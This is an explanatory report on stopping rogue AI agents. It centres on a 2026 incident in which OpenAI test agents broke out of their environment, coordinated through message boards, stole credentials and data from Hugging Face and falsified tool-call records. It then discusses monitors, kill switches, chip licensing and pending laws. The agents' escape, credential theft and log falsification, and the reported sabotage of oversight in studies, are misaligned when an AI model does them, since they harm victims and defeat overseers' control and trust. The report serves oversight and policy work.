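| 29 July | OpenAI | That saved version | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

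All 1,200 agents depended on OpenAI's test platform and model servers, so OpenAI had chokepoints from the start, but it had difficulty deciding to use them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

The responders had found the message board by 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand its significance in early July. The stop on 5 July therefore dealt with a broken service and stolen credentials, but not with agents working together. Within about a day of the test resuming, agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board.

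### How Hugging Face stopped agents it couldn't identify

The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came nearly 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the company's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The security team had cut the agents' network access by then, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read also show the agents losing access that day.

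Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) lists the other measures. The company closed the routes the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It could do this without knowing which model was behind the attack, because it controlled everything it needed to cut off.

A faster switch would have made little difference. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, of which noze dates 7,677 to 11 July, the busiest day. That is roughly five a minute, so a two-minute delay would have allowed about 11 more. The true rate was probably higher, since the company couldn't recover everything, but the delay that mattered was the two days before anyone cut the connection. Several of the company's security systems had produced warnings, noze reports, but it didn't link those warnings to each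 other during the attack. It says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's measures also don't fully explain the attack's decline. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All the central coordinators they had identified were gone by that morning. Activity fell sharply, but other agents downloaded source code the next day. Stopping the coordinators may slow an attack without ending it, because the remaining agents still have the shared tools and stolen credentials.

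### How OpenAI found and stopped the source

After Hugging Face cut them off, the agents turned up inside OpenAI's own systems. An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. (The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment to 20 July, but its table of events lists these stops on 19 July.) Between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping runs.

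Some of that day's damage came from keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared package store. Agents running on a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier runs could not have prevented this unless somebody had also cleared the store. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts.

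Nobody had yet connected the two investigations. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

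Perez says it took four days to identify the source, counting from Hugging Face's public disclosure. It took seven days from when Hugging Face cut the agents off, and nine from when they first accessed its systems. A victim can stop an attack on itself without knowing the source, but the same agents can still attack someone else until somebody identifies the operator.

OpenAI has since said that it is building tools to halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is much shorter than five and a half hours, but 100 agents each acting once a second could take 360,000 actions in that time. OpenAI is therefore also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers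 an alert.

The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that judgement in hindsight, after missing the breach, and the monitors depend on records the agents may be able to falsify. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had made the record of a tool call misleading in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they warn that more extensive falsification could be harder to spot. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and anyone who wants such a monitor to trigger a kill switch needs to know which is right.

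Monitoring can miss attacks even when the records are accurate. Axios reports that when Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, it missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight all ten times.

### What each organisation can cut off

Agents that belong to somebody else usually depend on several organisations, each of which can remove something different.

| Who | What they can cut off | What they can't reach |
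|---|---|---|
| Victim | Its own network, accounts and credentials | The agents themselves, and their other targets |
| Model provider | The model's replies to one customer, or to everyone | Agents that run on another model or a downloaded one |
| Cloud host | The rented machine, with its storage and connections | Agents on other machines |
| Network operator | Traffic to and from particular addresses | Work inside a machine, and traffic by other routes |

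A model provider can act most precisely when it knows which customer's API key the agents are using. Victims usually can't identify the key, because the attack reaches them from a rented machine or a public website and shows no sign of it. The provider may then have to search its own records for matching activity or withdraw the model from everyone.

Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users in June 2026, for a different reason. The US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them, Perez writes, and Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Providers have a strong reason to hesitate before doing this, because other customers lose access too.

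A cloud host can be more selective. In the July attack, the agents worked through a vulnerable application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. Modal's platform was not compromised, so the company could presumably have shut down that customer's container. This would have removed the agents' main base outside OpenAI, but it would not have stopped the agents themselves, and they might have found another base.

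Network operators would have had more trouble stopping the agents. According to noze, the agents passed commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites, using more than a hundred disposable addresses on one service alone. An operator blocking individual addresses would have had to keep finding new ones, and blocking whole sites would have cut off their legitimate users. OpenAI, the operator closest to the agents, had the best chance because it could close the exit from its own research network without affecting anyone else's traffic, and it did so on 20 July.

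Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security similarly told IT Brew that companies should control their own agents and use ordinary security measures to keep out other people's. For the invoice company, this means the bank should refuse a stranger's agent just as it would refuse a human thief.

### Copies and models anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can start new agents. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work on the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still in use. OpenAI had missed this version even though it owned every copy and was looking for them, probably because the version had received little traffic. OpenAI also moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies it found elsewhere, so that nobody could restart the agents from a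 forgotten file.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can take down the download page, but it can't recall copies that people already have, and it has no endpoint to close. That leaves the machine's owner, the cloud host that rents it out, and the services the agent tries to use to stop the agent. If an attacker runs the agent on a machine in their own office, only the police or the electricity company could switch it off, apart from the attacker.

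When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know whether the attacker was using a hosted model or one with public weights. Its own measures would have worked equally well against either. But if the weights had been public, no model provider could have shut the agents down a week later, and the attacker could have moved on to another victim.

The same independence can help defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. A rule that gave the provider a remote stop for every model would remove one risk, but people handling an emergency could then lose their tools in the middle of it.

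### Chips that need a licence to run

Even if nobody can withdraw a model, it may be possible to cut off its computing power. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposed AI chips that, as Axios describes them, would need an operating licence and would stop running without one. This could stop an agent whether it runs on downloaded weights or on a hosted model.

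A licence could also expire unless somebody renewed it, just as a sub-agent's credentials expire without heartbeats. The licence would then lapse even on a hidden or disconnected machine.

Versions of the technology the proposal needs already exist, but CNAS says they would have to be hardened against sophisticated attempts to get round them. An attacker who owns a chip can work on it for as long as they like, with less risk of being noticed than someone attacking the invoice company's gateway. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip has the mechanism. Otherwise, a buyer could avoid the licence by buying chips in a country that didn't require it.

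Even with both in place, the switch would be slow and blunt. If a licence lasted one day, 100 agents each acting once a second could still take up to 8.64 million actions after the issuer decided not to renew it. A one-minute licence would cut that to 6,000, but a brief failure at the issuer would then halt whole data centres, just as it would halt the systems that depend on short-lived bank tokens.

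The issuer also needs to know which chips the agents are using. Nobody established until 20 July 2026 that the attack came from OpenAI. Refusing licences to the data centre involved would also have stopped other customers' or researchers' work on the same chips. An attacker who stole the issuer's signing keys might be able to license any chip, or perhaps halt all of them. Chips sold before the requirement took effect would keep working without a licence, so for years the switch would not cover some chips.

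Chip licences would be more useful for keeping large numbers of powerful chips away from an organisation over months than for stopping a particular agent within hours. They would also give the issuer great power over everybody who uses the chips, which raises the question of who should have that power.

### Why a universal switch looks unlikely

Rebholz told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

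They are right about a switch for all AI. Even if each of a million copies shut down with probability 0.99999, about ten would keep running on average. Chip licences that applied only to the most advanced chips would not cover Wilson's phones and laptops. A model small enough to run on a laptop is probably less dangerous than OpenAI's research model, but small models are improving too.

However, few emergencies require stopping everything. Hugging Face and OpenAI ended the July attack by acting separately on systems they already controlled. A universal switch would also do a lot of harm if someone used it by mistake. ITPro reports that smaller companies would be at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

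Many companies can't yet stop even their own agents with confidence. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The 79% figure needs some caution because Kiteworks sells data-security products. Companies without a tested shutdown method could start by listing their agents and running a shutdown drill on one of them, which doesn't require a universal switch or a new kind of chip.

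## Who decides to stop an agent, and what does the law require?

A company that has tested its switch still needs somebody to use it. At 14:10 the clerk had seen the forged account number, knew which agent had read the invoice and had permission to stop it. In a larger organisation, a supplier might notice the missing money, an engineer might know which agent sent it, and the manager who could order a stop might be asleep.

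Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides most of the problem by implying that engineers only have to build a reliable button. A company or legislature also has to decide who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it, and whose knowledge counts.

### Why people don't press the button

In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The second rescue didn't require a better button, though two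 accidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference.

Trained people hesitate too. Pilots have the controls and the authority to abandon a landing, and they are supposed to do it if the approach becomes unstable. Perez cites a 2017 aviation study which found that they do so in only about 3% of those cases.

A clerk has an extra reason to hesitate to stop the agent, because a false alarm will be the clerk's fault, while the agent may get the blame for a missed fraud. A company can reduce this hesitation by promising in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith. The clerk can also be blamed for the agent's mistakes. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without really controlling it.

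The more disruption a shutdown would cause, the more authority someone should need to order it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. At the invoice company, the clerk could be allowed to block payments without asking anyone, but only to recommend cutting off the model, since that would also stop payroll.

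### How sure does anyone need to be?

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a needless stop costs the company $200 in staff time and late fees, and a forged payment costs $20,000. If the probability of fraud is p, stopping costs (1 - p) × $200 on average and carrying on costs p × $20,000. Stopping is cheaper whenever p is above 200/20,200, or about 1%, so the clerk doesn't need to be close to certain of fraud to justify a stop.

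An automatic trigger can use the same threshold. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of forged payments and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, and that one payment in 1,000 is forged. Out of 10,000 payments, it will flag about 200 genuine ones and 9.5 of the 10 forgeries, so only 4.5% of its alarms are real. Acting on every alarm is still worthwhile, because the needless stops cost about $40,000, or $200 each, and the real ones prevent $190,000 in losses. But if each needless stop cost $2,000, the company would lose more from false alarms than from the fraud. A needless stop could easily cost that much if the monitor halted every agent in the company instead of holding one payment.

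Automatic triggers are most useful where a person would be too slow, or where no single action looks bad enough to stop. Perez describes agents that drift into violations through a series of steps that each look sensible. In one study, a simple monitor detected about 95% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every second, that is enough time for software to act but too little for a person.

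However, a monitor measures only what its designer chose to measure. It might miss a forged invoice for an ordinary amount, while a clerk would notice that the invoice is in capitals, which the supplier never uses. People, in turn, pay less attention when they watch something that rarely goes wrong. Perez notes that when researchers had models try to sabotage human oversight, the models succeeded as much through the overseers' growing trust as through their own skill. It seems best to let the monitor impose a short hold by itself and have a person decide whether to extend it.

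### One person to stop, two to restart

Whoever can stop an agent can also disrupt the business that depends on it, so the switch is a target. An attacker might use it to halt payments, or disable it before stealing money. Disabling the switch may be harder to notice. Perez points out that investigators found the Triton malware, which attacked a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

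Protecting a stop switch from misuse can also make it harder to use in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

Requiring two people to approve a stop involves the same trade-off. Suppose the company can reach each of two managers within five minutes 90% of the time, independently. If either can order a stop, the order will come too late in 1% of emergencies. If both must approve, it will come too late in 19%. In return, a thief with one manager's login can no longer halt the business. If each login has a 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief could order a stop falls from about 2% to 0.01%.

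One person should be enough to order a narrow stop that staff can easily reverse, such as holding payments. Two-person approval makes more sense for a stop that would halt the whole company, and for restarting an agent, where a few minutes' delay rarely matters. The second person also has to look at independent evidence, because two managers who rely on the agent's own summary give little more protection than one.

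### What state should the agent stop in?

Under US workplace-safety law, a court order to stop a hazardous operation must let workers shut it down in "a safe and orderly manner", because a sudden halt can be dangerous. In a chemical plant, for example, closing the wrong valve first could cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

Somebody has to define a similar safe state for agents before an emergency. For the invoice agent, it might mean that no new payments can go out, the ledger matches the bank's records, and a person has a list of anything unfinished. For an agent that runs physical equipment, a safe state may have to include somebody else taking over. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would leave the plants down, and they would take days to recover.

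The company also has to preserve evidence. Ending a container can destroy its memory and temporary files, which may hold the only record of what the agent read or which other programs it started. Staff should therefore refuse payments and cut the network, then copy the container's contents before ending it. They should also record which model version and instructions the agent used, since either may change before the investigation begins.

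The company also needs written conditions for restarting the agent. It might require that someone first find the cause, close the route the attacker used and reconcile the ledger. The agent could then return in stages, reading invoices for a day before it can pay them again. Without written conditions, the decision to restart will probably fall to whoever is under the most pressure to clear the backlog.

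### What a drill should test

A useful shutdown drill would start with evidence of a problem, such as a planted invoice with a forged account number, to test whether anyone notices. It would take place while the person who usually decides to stop the agent is on holiday. The agent would have a sub-agent running, a payment queued and a scheduled job due that night, with all test payments going to an account the company owns. Pressing the stop button when little is happening and watching a process end would test very little.

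During the drill, the company should record when four things happened: the first evidence appeared, somebody ordered the stop, the bank first refused a payment, and the last test payment left. The gap between the first two will often be the longest. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the agents behind the Hugging Face attack five and a half hours after an alert. A company that times only its software would miss a delay like that.

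Some drills should include a false alarm or a forged order to stop, because staff who stop everything on request would pass any drill scored only on speed. Drills should also include restarting the agent and a few hours of paying suppliers by hand. If nobody remembers how to make those payments, people will be reluctant to stop the agent in a real emergency.

### Redirecting an agent instead of killing it

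Redirecting an agent is arguably better than killing it in most cases. The operator could take away one tool, slow the agent down, or pass risky requests to a less capable system while the rest of the work continues. This avoids most of the damage from an abrupt halt, so people may be willing to do it on weaker evidence.

Aviation provides some support for this. Some aircraft have software that overrides the pilots near the limits of safe flight and keeps the plane flying. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is an example closer to agents. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In the public version, classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) diverted any request involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. The public could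 still use the stronger model for ordinary work.

These examples show that redirection can preserve useful work, but they don't show that it is usually the better choice. Someone demonstrated a way around the classifiers. A redirected agent also keeps running, so if an attacker controls the invoice agent, it can still email suppliers after losing its payment tool. Redirection suits a fault that the operator understands. A full stop is safer when nobody knows what the agent is doing or why.

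### A stop wider than the order

The US Commerce Department responded to the bypass on 12 June, three days after the release, by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The order therefore cut off American users whom it didn't mention. Perez reports that the government cited the bypass but didn't publish the order or disclose any specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right about the danger without seeing the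 evidence.

The stop was broad because a company can carry out an order only as narrowly as its controls allow. Anthropic could have obeyed more precisely if it had already held reliable records of its users' nationality, though collecting them from every user would have reduced their privacy. The invoice company would face a smaller version of this problem if the bank ordered it to stop "the agent that paid the forged invoice" and all its agents shared one login.

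Anthropic restored full access after training a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass. The models came back because Anthropic repaired the redirection, which suggests a narrower response might have been possible from the start. It would still have taken time to build, and the government may have thought the risk too great to wait.

### How often does anybody stop a harmful system?

Perez checked about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to see whether anyone had stopped the system. Nobody had in roughly 80% (about 970) of the 1,213 incidents that remained after exclusions.

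Two language models from different companies independently read and classified each incident under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. This makes it harder to adjust the categories to suit a theory, and using two companies' models reduces the effect of one model's quirks. But language models are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that both are right. Some of the judgements were also difficult, such as whether a stop would have been possible when none occurred.

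The 80% figure could also overstate how often stops fail in general, because a case may never reach the database if somebody stops the system before it does much harm. A report may also leave out a stop that did happen. In some cases, a stop can undo little of the harm. For example, switching off the program that made a faked video won't bring the video back once it has spread. The figure is best read as a description of publicly reported harms, not as the chance that a company's kill switch will fail.

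Perez asked what was lacking in cases where a stop was possible but didn't happen. For harms involving information, money or society, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority, because somebody could intervene in practice but had no clear right to. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical means. A law that only establishes who may stop an agent would therefore leave the larger problem, the lack of technical means, unsolved.

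Stops were also more common for more autonomous systems. An agent keeps working, so people have time to interrupt it, while a single false answer is over at once. This could explain the pattern even if agents are harder to stop. Perez treats the pattern as an early indication, which seems about right.

### What the law requires now

Perez also reviewed forty laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding duties to stop a system or to be able to stop it. None fully explains how different organisations should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

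The best-known provision is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the organisation using the system must arrange for someone to oversee it. A separate article requires that organisation to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

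The Act doesn't define a safe state for each kind of system, specify what evidence justifies pressing the button, or set conditions for a restart. It also doesn't explicitly require the button to be outside the system's access. A button that the agent could disable might still fail to meet the requirement, because the overseer couldn't rely on it, but a regulator or court would have to interpret the text that way.

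These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act in any case.

Korea has an "emergency shutdown" provision for intelligent information services, but it applies only when a government agency requests it. In the United States, Perez found no AI-specific law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. State laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

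### What Congress has proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the current federal proposals. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. Those companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely.

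The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotaging a lawful shutdown order, hiding from a monitoring system, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get neither its own switch nor direct access to the company's servers. This avoids creating a single government switch that attackers could target, but the government would depend on the company's switch working.

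The bill deals with several of the problems from June. The response must be proportionate, and when Homeland Security writes the detailed rules, it must consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an older version. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it has complied, which officials must then verify. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and can also go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force during reconsideration, which makes sense in an emergency but makes a mistaken order more expensive.

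Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company earning $500 million a year from its models, that is about fifteen times its daily revenue from them. For one earning $50 billion, it is about 15% of a day's revenue, so the largest developers might lose less money by paying than by stopping.

There are also gaps in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives would need to close:

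- Incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".
- A company escapes liability for a technical defect if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, this might excuse a kill switch that failed during an emergency.
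- The bill doesn't require companies to test their switches beforehand, and has no conditions for restarting a model after an order.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to include a kill switch, which the company, not the government, would activate, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The company knows its own system best, but it also loses money by stopping it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, but that requires every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. This is a reasonable question about a broad mandate, and size thresholds like those in the House bill are one way to address it.

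The Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to help businesses and federal agencies see dangerous agents on their own networks and stop them, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to publish standards and best practices, Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares this to putting a driver's licence on every agent. That seems to oversell it, because drivers must hold a licence and NIST's guidance is normally voluntary. Still, companies can't stop agents they don't know they have, and the other bills do little to help companies find them.

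Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit systems that surpass human abilities or can subvert a shutdown command, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*.

| Law or bill | Who must be able to stop what | Who may order a stop | Must the switch be beyond the system's reach? | Status |
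|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it | Not specified, though the organisation using the system must suspend it in some cases | Not stated | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers, their most powerful models | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Not stated; sabotaging a shutdown can trigger an order | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
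| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers, advanced models sold in the US | The developer | Not part of Kennedy's public description | Fast-track blocked 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations, agents on their own networks | The organisation | Would depend on NIST's standards | Introduced September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans certain systems instead | Not applicable | Bans systems able to subvert a shutdown | Introduced September 2026 |

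The AI Kill Switch Act is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. Congress had passed none of these bills when Perez finished the October version of the article, and any that haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The missing requirement

The AI Kill Switch Act treats interference with a shutdown as an emergency but does not require companies to make such interference impossible. The government could order a shutdown because a model had sabotaged an earlier one, and the company might then have to use the same switch.

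The Sanders and Casar bill addresses this, but it puts the requirement on the AI system, and whether a system can subvert a shutdown depends a lot on how it is deployed. The same model might be harmless behind a gateway in a separate trust domain but able to disable its switch on a server where it has administrator rights. A ban on the model would be too broad because it would also cover the first deployment, and a developer could test the model in the first setting and sell it for use in the second.

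A better rule would cover the deployment. It could require the operator to show that none of the agent's credentials can change the switch, and that somebody has tested this. Perez similarly argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get round. Perez proposes a duty to keep a working stop at each place where an agent can be halted, emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence that would justify a stop, and backup channels in case the stop fails.

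Such a duty would be costly for small firms, and a regulator would need engineers who could check the claims. But much of the work is listing the agents' accounts, permissions and connections, which a company needs to do anyway to be able to stop them. Until the law imposes this duty, the invoice company can use its contracts to require its agent's supplier to show who can stop the agent, how quickly, and what the agent could do to prevent a shutdown.
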